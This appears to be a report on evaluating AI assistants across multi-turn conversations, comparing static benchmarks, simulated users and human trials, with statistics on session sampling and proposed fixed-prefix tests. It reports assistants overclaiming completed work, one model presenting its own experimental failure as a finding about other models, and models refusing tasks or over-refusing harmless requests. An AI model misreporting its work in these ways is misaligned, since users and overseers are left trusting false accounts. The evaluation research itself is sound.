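*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) adapted 414 of the split instructions and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 55.4 percent. The table shows how much the drop depended on the task.

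| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, complete | GPT-5.6 Luna, in pieces | Claude Sonnet 5, complete | Claude Sonnet 5, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96 | 93 | 97 | 88 |
| Maths | 95 | 77 | 95 | 65 |
| Calling software functions | 87 | 41 | 95 | 51 |
| Database queries | 94 | 43 | 94 | 42 |

The database results look suspicious because five of the eight models, of very different sizes, scored between 42 and 43 percent with split instructions. Something in the tasks or the scoring may be keeping their scores at the same level, in which case part of the average drop comes from the test rather than the models.

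The study also tested extra turns that add no new information. After the user asked two questions about a requirement without changing it, accuracy was 4.4 points lower on average. The effect varied widely. On code, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 58 percent, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 93 to 92. In longer versions with four of the models, four such pairs of questions lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. When the user instead proposed four changes and rejected each one, accuracy fell by 20.8 points. Extra length alone therefore does some harm, but much less than spreading out the information or discussing changes that the user then rejects. In 60 percent of the cases that newly failed after a rejected proposal, the final answer contained what the user had rejected.

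Real users also change the task itself. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took a benchmark task as the user's last request and invented the conversation leading up to it, so they could still score the final answer automatically. When the user added details, revised others and switched between related tasks over seven messages, GPT 5.5's accuracy on maths fell from 99 to 80.5 percent. Two task switches alone reduced it to 87.5 percent, while two late details or two revisions lowered it by only two or three points. On database tasks with switches, restating the current request in full at every turn raised the model's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it reached with a single complete request.

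GPT 5.5's performance in maths fell far less when details came late than GPT-5.6 Luna's did in the other study. Tack and colleagues held back only two details, while Chen and colleagues revealed the whole problem gradually, but the earlier experiment, which split problems into two to eight pieces, suggests that this difference shouldn't matter much. The models and the wording of the user's messages also differed, so it is unclear why GPT 5.5's performance fell less.

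The drop isn't inevitable. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer requests split across turns as they would answer complete ones, and the models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-turn performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lacking the ability to do it.

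In coding sessions, a later change can also break something that worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including the older GPT-4o, on 542 eight-turn tasks. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 percent of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. An assistant's report that was accurate at turn three can therefore be false by turn eight, and repeating it without checking again is overclaiming.

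But some failures in long conversations have causes other than length. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) examined 1,875 real conversations that had at least four user messages and that a filter had flagged as likely to contain problems. A language model found a substantive fault by the assistant in 1,354 of them, but only 47.5 percent of those faults matched one of six problems specific to long conversations.

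### When the simulated user drifts

The simulated user can also lose its way. Suppose it departs from its role in 2 percent of its turns, for example by revealing a fact that it should have withheld. The probability that a session with *n* user turns contains at least one departure is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a simulator stays in its role on 98 percent of turns, and lapses are independent, the chance of at least one lapse is about 10 percent in 5 turns, 40 percent in 25 and 73 percent in 65. In long tests, these lapses would compromise a large share of the sessions.

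The calculation assumes that every turn carries the same risk, whatever happened before. If departures cluster, fewer sessions will have any, but those sessions will have more of them. With 25 turns and a 2 percent rate, the share of sessions affected could be as low as 2 percent, if a few simulated users were out of character throughout, or as high as 50 percent, if no session had more than one departure. If the risk grows as the conversation goes on, a rate measured in short sessions will be too low for long ones.

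There is evidence that simulated users drift from their roles as a conversation goes on. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. Every four turns, four LLM judges rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, and the ratings drifted over the conversation. Repeating the full role description slowed this drift by 35 to 38 percent, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. Instructions written to correct the particular symptoms that had drifted slowed it by 87 percent, but the program that wrote them used the same judges' ratings that measured the result. No method stopped the drift. Some of it may be realistic, since a real student would also mention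 some symptoms less as the conversation moved on.

Drift is easy to miss. *SPASM* (2026) measures it by asking the simulated person the same questions about motives and goals at intervals and comparing the answers with those given before the conversation. But earlier research cited by Leins and colleagues found that models can keep answering such questions in character while their behaviour in the conversation changes. Drift affects goals as well as manner. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 91 percent of tasks with one detail, but rarely for tasks with seven. For real users, the share fell only from 88 to 82 percent.

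Discarding every session with a departure can favour the worse assistant. If a good assistant finishes in 5 user turns and a stubborn one takes 25, the tester would discard about 10 percent of the good assistant's sessions and 40 percent of the stubborn one's. The remaining sessions would make stubbornness look rarer than it is. It is safer to keep all the sessions, mark where each departure happened and check whether the failure came before it.

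### Sessions as the unit of sampling

Long sessions produce a lot of data, which makes results look more precise than they are. Leins and colleagues collected 604,800 ratings from only 1,200 independent conversations. Turns in the same session share a user, a task and a history, so they tend to go well or badly together. If the assistant has settled on the template, its next five edits are not independent evidence of how strongly it tends to stick with earlier choices.

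Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent turns the data are worth:

effective number of turns = total turns ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of turns per session, and ρ measures how alike turns in the same session are, from 0 if they are no more alike than turns from different sessions to 1 if they are all the same. Suppose a tester observes a failure in 30 percent of 2,500 turns, from 100 sessions of 25 turns each.

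| ρ | Effective number of turns | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.2 | 431 | ±4.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±9.0 points |

Turns within a session are related, so a tester who treats them as independent could report a difference between two assistants that is due only to chance. To avoid this, the tester can calculate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole sessions at random from the data. Repeated runs of one scenario are also related. Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations, but from 600 instructions, so more runs of those instructions would add little evidence about how the models handle new tasks.

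Sessions with real people also vary a lot. The study by Dou and colleagues included 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 35 percent of the pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't.

Users who leave early also distort the results. Suppose the assistant is stubborn in 30 of 100 sessions. If 20 of those 30 users give up by the tenth turn and everyone else stays, only 10 of the remaining 80 sessions involve a stubborn assistant. The rate seems to fall from 30 to 12.5 percent, although the assistant hasn't improved. Testers should therefore count a user's departure as an outcome, not as missing data.

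### Tested lengths and real ones

Most tests are about as long as a typical session but much shorter than the longest sessions. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), for example, tells its simulated user that a conversation about a task usually takes 4 to 8 turns.

| Test | User turns per session |
|---|---|
| Gul and colleagues, training UserLM-2.0 | at most 5 |
| *Mind2Dialogue*, conversations about a task | about 4 to 8 |
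| Tack and colleagues, main test | up to 7 |
| Leins and colleagues | 14 |
| SPINE, arguments about false claims | up to 25 |
| Zhou and colleagues, replayed sessions | at most 30 |

A short test covers the usual command-line coding session, but not the one in twenty that has 59 or more user messages. Even Zhou and colleagues' limit of 30 would cut off many of their harder sessions, which have a median of 26.

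User turns are also an incomplete measure of length, because a coding agent may run a hundred commands between two messages. In the software tasks that Tack and colleagues used, GPT 5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero, largely because it reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn. The drop is therefore better evidence of the limit's effect than of whether the model understood the changing request.

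### Which failures need a long session

An assistant can overclaim in its first reply, as long as it has done some work to report on. A tester needs more turns only to see whether the assistant repeats an outdated report, or whether the user discovers the truth and what the assistant then says.

The first reply can also show that the assistant failed to ask a necessary question, but the user loses time to that failure later. Some clarification failures can occur only in a longer session, such as asking again for something the user has already said, or failing to ask when a new request makes an old answer doubtful.

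Testing for stubbornness requires at least two user messages, a request and then a good reason to change course, followed by the assistant's next action. This short exchange can reveal whether the assistant ignores the correction. The tester needs a longer conversation to see whether an assistant accepts the correction but later returns to its old assumption. For example, the simulated manager could explain that the template is not the cause, move on to other work for ten or twenty turns, and then report a new problem with the dates. The tester could then check whether the assistant opens the template again.

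## Static benchmarks and simulated users weighed against each other

Many of the problems with simulated users come from the language model playing the user, which may give away a fact, drift from its role or approve bad work. A static benchmark has no such model. It gives every assistant the same items, so a tester can compare two assistants item by item, and others can repeat the comparison as long as both assistants remain available.

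Static benchmarks are usually cheaper too. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using about 1,050 hours of processor time plus commercial models. Wu and colleagues limited UserSWE, their test of coding agents with a simulated developer, to 72 tasks because each one requires a whole session and a new round of software tests after every turn. Running Claude Fable 5.1 cost an average of 710 yuan per task, or about 51,000 yuan for the full set. Part of the difference comes from the coding, which is expensive even without a simulated user.

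Anyone can also inspect a static item. In one from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A reader can see that a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. A simulated user's fault may appear in only a few sessions, so somebody has to read many transcripts to find it. But inspection depends on what the developers publish. The research group Epoch AI looked at eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

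Static benchmarks can test for opposite errors as well. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, which a model could do perfectly by refusing everything. Researchers built over-refusal benchmarks from harmless requests that a cautious model might turn down. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to have lower over-refusal scores, so either benchmark alone would have been misleading. Testers can pair items in the same way to test clarification, as Ambig-SWE did with full and vague reports.

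### Unrepresentative items, contamination and faulty scoring

Bean and colleagues' review is the broadest evidence on how developers build benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them to 522 with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts select and examine the final 445. About 78 percent of these papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12 percent took their items only from easily obtained datasets.

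Convenient benchmark items can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a maths competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on AIME therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers. A clarification benchmark made by deleting details from complete exam questions could have a similar weakness, because users may leave out different details.

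The review shows how common certain practices are, not how many benchmarks give wrong results, since a benchmark can be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity. When two experts examined the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the 445 benchmarks were interactive, so the percentages don't describe static benchmarks alone.

Contamination, where a model has seen the test items in training, is a separate problem. About 43 percent of the reviewed benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, which makes contamination more likely. It normally inflates scores, but it could lower them in a clarification test. A model that remembers the complete request can fill in the missing detail without asking, and the tester will count this as a failure to ask. This violates the occasion premise, because the model had no need to ask.

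Using a simulated user doesn't prevent contamination, since the scenarios may also be public and the model playing the user may have seen them. Adding new items is a better remedy for both static benchmarks and simulated-user evaluations, and UserSWE can keep drawing new tasks from recent software projects.

Scoring can also fail correct work or pass faulty work. In one UserSWE task, the agent had to convert a battery's voltage to a percentage. Its code gave the right values but failed the test, which required a function with the name used in the official fix. Wu and colleagues cite a study of web agents in which rule-based checks recognised only 55.9 percent of the runs that an expert had judged successful. Weak tests can pass work that they should fail. In the asynchronous conversion that Greenblatt described, for example, the tests passed because they still ran the old code.

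UserSWE lets a judging model rewrite a test that seems to reject correct work. The rewritten test must pass with the agent's code and fail with the original faulty code, and a second model must confirm that it still checks the required behaviour. The judging models asked to rewrite a test in about 15 percent of runs, and 51 percent of these requests succeeded. Without this procedure, the benchmark would have marked some correct work as wrong.

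A benchmark with a simulated user can still have faulty tasks or scoring. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who ran τ-bench with human users, note that a 2025 audit by Zhu and colleagues found both problems in it. Scoring by the final state of the database carries one risk. If the shop's policy forbids what the customer wants, the database should end up unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could pass unless the task also required it to tell the customer something.

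LLM judges can distort rankings too. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether they used an LLM judge, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings. All of these benchmarks were single-turn, but tests with simulated users often depend on LLM judges too. If one judge scores stubbornness, clarification and overclaiming, and the assistants rank in a similar order on all three, the judge's biases may be the reason.

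### Predicting how people will do

Some of the researchers behind the benchmark review also directly compared static tests, simulated users and people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each received up to two of ten written scenarios about someone with symptoms, such as a persistent headache. Participants had to choose what care to seek, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search and health sites.

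The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models and repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People using the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

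People who weren't assigned a model were about as good at choosing care as those who were, and better at naming conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with people. Sometimes the model never learned enough to suggest the right condition, and sometimes the user didn't adopt a correct suggestion.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those users mentioned further symptoms later. In the other 9, the model may have failed to ask for clarification, since a doctor would normally ask about symptoms a patient doesn't think to mention. This problem could not arise when the models received the whole scenario at once.

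The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a static benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users succeeded.

At naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores were closer to real people's than the scores of the models alone, but they were still at least 26 points too high. The models alone scored at least 60 points too high. At choosing care, the simulated patients' scores were no closer to people's than those of the models alone.

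The simulated patients also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. For naming conditions, the regression slopes between simulated and real success were between −0.17 and −0.01, so there was essentially no relationship. For choosing care, they were between 0.20 and 0.33. These slopes are low partly because the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong about care in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. If simulated success ranges from 0 to 100 percent and human success only from 20 to 60, the slope can't exceed 0.4 even when both put the scenarios in the same order. These all-or-nothing results can't explain the slopes near zero for naming conditions.

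The trial is strong evidence that neither static benchmarks nor simulated users can reliably estimate how many people an assistant will help. It is weaker evidence about whether they can help choose between assistants, because people did similarly badly with all three. The evidence is also limited because the models date from 2024, the simulated patients were prompted but not trained for the role, and the participants were not actually ill.

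Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made a closer comparison by turning benchmark questions into conversations. They took 396 questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The workers earned a small bonus for each correct answer and could ask the chatbot whatever they liked.

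GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 points higher than Llama's when the models were tested without users. The gap was only 9 points when people used the chatbots, and 5 when they had first tried the question themselves. A developer could reasonably choose the cheaper model because of these smaller gaps, which the benchmark would not have shown.

Only 34 percent of the conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the user nearly copied the question, the chatbot answered it and the user accepted the answer. Other users asked something related but left out details. When users ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself, it had given them the correct answer only 36 percent of the time. In most of the other cases, it gave no clear answer. Users therefore usually went wrong because the conversation hadn't produced the correct answer, rather than because they didn't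 believe the chatbot.

Conversation could also help. With GPT-4o's assistance, some users correctly answered questions that the model got wrong more than nine times out of ten when it worked alone. In about half of those conversations, GPT-4o itself had given the right answer.

Chang and colleagues then tested how well five methods predicted people's success on held-out questions. In the table, a higher correlation and a lower average error (in percentage points) mean better predictions.

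| Method | GPT-4o, correlation | GPT-4o, error | Llama, correlation | Llama, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, model answers with a letter | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Static, model answers freely | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Prompted simulator from earlier work | 0.50 | 18 | 0.43 | 22 |
| New simulator, before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| New simulator, after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

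Letting the model answer in free text greatly improved the static test. Adding a prompted simulator did not clearly improve on the free-text test for GPT-4o, and it made the predictions worse for Llama. Before training, the new simulator rarely reproduced people's mistakes, so it predicted too many perfect scores. After Chang and colleagues trained it on real conversations, it gave the best predictions for both chatbots, although its advantage over the free-text test was small for Llama.

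The simulator was trained on conversations from the same study, in which people answered other questions with the same two chatbots. The results therefore show that it can handle new questions, but not that it can predict success with a new assistant. Training it also required human data, so unless suitable conversations already exist, it does little to help a tester avoid recruiting people.

### Performance in real work and over several turns

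Leading on benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) had six models do tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. None met the standard for employees, even though two of them lead Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

An earlier round of the test suggests why benchmark scores can overstate the quality of a model's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work requiring judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that checked only whether the code worked might not penalise that conclusion,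 even though it would badly mislead readers.

In that round, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. The round had only eleven tasks, so a few of them could change a model's average considerably, and all eleven came from one organisation. The models worked without a user to correct them, so the results don't measure how well they would do in a conversation.

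UserSWE tests what happens when a user does correct the agent. Each task comes with fixed information, including a precise and a vague description of the problem, and a correct and a wrong idea about its cause. In the paper's example, exported dates come out a day early because the program converts the time zone twice. One simulated developer reports that the dates are a day early, while another writes only that the export "looks off" and blames the template.

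Wu and colleagues based these differences on 13,530 real sessions in which a coding assistant changed code. The developer opened with a clear symptom but no suggested cause in 53 percent of them, a vague symptom and no cause in 23 percent, and a clear symptom with the right cause in 19 percent. Developers suggested a wrong cause in fewer than 3 percent, so a test with the same mix has few cases that show whether an agent gives way to a mistaken user.

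The table shows the percentage of tasks the four leading agents had solved after a given number of turns. The first column comes from a separate set of 42 ordinary single-turn tasks.

| Agent | Single-turn tasks | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Grok-4.6 | 59.5 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
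| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9 | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 81.9 |

Claude Fable 5.1 led on the single-turn tasks and after one turn, but it was last of the four agents after eight turns. Wu and colleagues conclude that single-turn results can't be used to judge how well an agent works interactively. The large improvement after the first turn supports this, but the final order is much less certain. GPT-6 Astra finished ahead of two other agents by one task out of 72. Among all eleven agents, only 5 of the 55 pairs differed reliably in how many tasks they solved by the end. Fable also refused some tasks, which counted as failures.

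UserSWE's main score takes account of speed and separates 17 of the 55 pairs. If the agent solves the task, it receives:

score = (*K* + 1 − *k*) ÷ *K*

Here *K* is the maximum number of turns and *k* is the number the agent uses. A turn in which the agent only asks a question counts as half a turn. With a limit of five turns, an agent scores 1.0 if it succeeds on its first attempt, 0.9 if it asks one question first and 0.8 if it needs a second attempt.

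This score can discourage useful questions. Suppose an agent is 60 percent sure what the developer wants, and a correction always fixes a wrong guess on the second attempt. Guessing then scores an average of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, which is higher than asking scores. Yet in the earlier example with the same odds, asking saved the user three minutes. The number of turns is evidently a poor proxy for the user's time when checking a wrong attempt takes much longer than answering a question.

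Results also depend on what the simulated user knows. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2026) found that models could recover from many failures when another model gave them hints, and concluded that single-turn benchmarks severely underestimate them. But the model giving hints could see the correct solution. One hint named the function, dataset and configuration the program should use, which few users could do. UserSWE avoids this by limiting the simulated developer to symptoms and tentative ideas.

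Even so, a user who is too helpful can raise scores. Wu and colleagues repeated 50 tasks with a developer who always described the symptom clearly and suggested the right cause. Three of the four agents scored higher than they had with the more realistic users, and one scored lower. The ranking of the four did not change, which modestly supports the stability premise.

The models that run UserSWE also add some variation. After each turn, one model judges the work and writes the user's next message, and a second model can rewrite the judgment and the message. GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote 62 percent of the decisions it reviewed, while Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25 percent. Each model was reviewing the other's decisions, so either Claude Opus 5 made more mistakes or GPT-5.6-Sol was stricter. The developers swap the two roles between tasks to limit this variation.

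### Premises and failures compared

The table compares the two instruments, first on the five premises and then on the three failures.

| | Static benchmark | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | The author creates it, but a model may remember the missing detail | The simulator may remove it by front-loading or accepting a mistake |
| Reaction | Nobody responds to what the assistant does | The user responds, but often too patiently or with too much knowledge |
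| Detection | Fixed keys are consistent but may reject good questions or equivalent work | End-state checks have the same faults, and satisfaction scores and LLM judges add others |
| Stability | Depends on the items, instructions and answer format | Also depends on the simulator, its instructions and the session length |
| Transfer | Poor in the medical trial and limited in ChatBench | No clear advantage for prompted simulators, some for one trained on similar conversations |
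| Stubbornness | Visible only if the item contains a correction | Repeated persistence is visible if the user objects as people do |
| Clarification failure | Paired items show whether the assistant asks when it should | Later turns show what the answer was worth, but usually not the user's effort |
| Overclaiming | The author can fix exactly what evidence the assistant has | The user can question the report, but may also reward a false one |

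The clearest advantage of simulated users is that they react to the assistant, since only an interactive test can show what an assistant's mistake leads to. They are worth using when the tester wants to know how often an assistant recovers from mistakes or how much work it leaves to the user. A static item is better for testing whether an assistant asks for a missing time zone, because it costs less to run and has no simulated user who might reveal the time zone before the assistant asks.

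Static benchmarks are not reliably better than simulated users at detection, as the battery task shows. The stronger arguments for them concern occasion and stability, where the tester has fewer things to control.

Neither static benchmarks nor simulated users can show that their results transfer to real users without tests on people. Simulated users look more realistic, but the evidence doesn't consistently favour them. A plain free-text test predicted people's success with Llama better than two prompted simulators did. However, those experiments measured correct answers, and an instrument could predict these well while missing every false report.

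### Fixed conversations with a scored next turn

In a fixed-prefix test, a kind of static benchmark, the tester gives every assistant the same earlier messages from a conversation and scores its next turn. OpenAI's replays of its staff's coding tasks worked much like this, with a language model simulating the tools. For assistants that act on files, the next turn should include everything the assistant does before it writes to the user again.

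The date bug can supply a prefix for each failure. Each needs a matched version in which the opposite behaviour would be right.

| Failure | What has happened in the prefix | Matched version | What to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubbornness | The manager reports wrong dates in the raw export file | She reports that the raw file is right and only the spreadsheet is wrong | Whether the assistant keeps working on the template |
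| Clarification failure | The assistant has searched the code and found no time zone | The code names the time zone | Whether it asks for the zone |
| Overclaiming | The export has run without an error message | The assistant has also compared all the dates, including summer ones, and they match | What it reports as checked and fixed |

The design is particularly useful for testing overclaiming, because the tester knows exactly what evidence the assistant has when it starts its turn and can see in the record any further checks it runs before reporting. In a free session, each assistant may run different checks, so two identical reports can differ in how well the evidence supports them. The tester can also sample a hundred replies from the same point without the time and compute needed to run a hundred complete sessions.

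Fixed prefixes can even capture some failures that take many turns to develop, such as returning to a rejected assumption. The test writer can script the intervening turns, so the tester only has to score what the assistant does when the problem with the dates recurs.

The main loss is that a prefix can't show how often an assistant would get into that situation. The rate of failure in use is:

failures per session = chance of reaching the situation × chance of failing there

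Suppose assistant A wrongly suspects the template in 10 percent of sessions and sticks to that suspicion after a correction in 40 percent of those, or 4 percent of all sessions. Assistant B wrongly suspects the template in 40 percent of sessions and sticks to it after a correction in 20 percent of those, or 8 percent of all sessions. A fixed-prefix test would correctly show that B is less stubborn once it has made the mistake, but a manager would encounter stubbornness twice as often with B.

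The assistant may also act differently because it has inherited decisions it would not have made. To check for this, the tester can take some prefixes from the assistant's own sessions and some from another assistant's, and compare the failure rates in similar situations. Using only its own sessions would be more natural, but then every assistant would face a different test.

A single turn also can't show what a question achieves. If the assistant asks about the time zone, the test ends before the answer arrives, so a judge has to decide whether the question was worth asking. A possible remedy, based on CollabLLM's training method, is to continue each conversation with a simulated user for a few turns. The simulator then has less time to drift, and it starts from a situation the tester chose. But its replies still need checking against those of real people.

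The right prefixes depend on the behavior being tested. Public coding sessions contain many points where a developer objected, and these make realistic tests of stubbornness. A test of overclaiming built from the same points would miss false reports that the user believed. To include those, a tester should draw completion reports at random, cut each conversation just before the report, and check the work independently.
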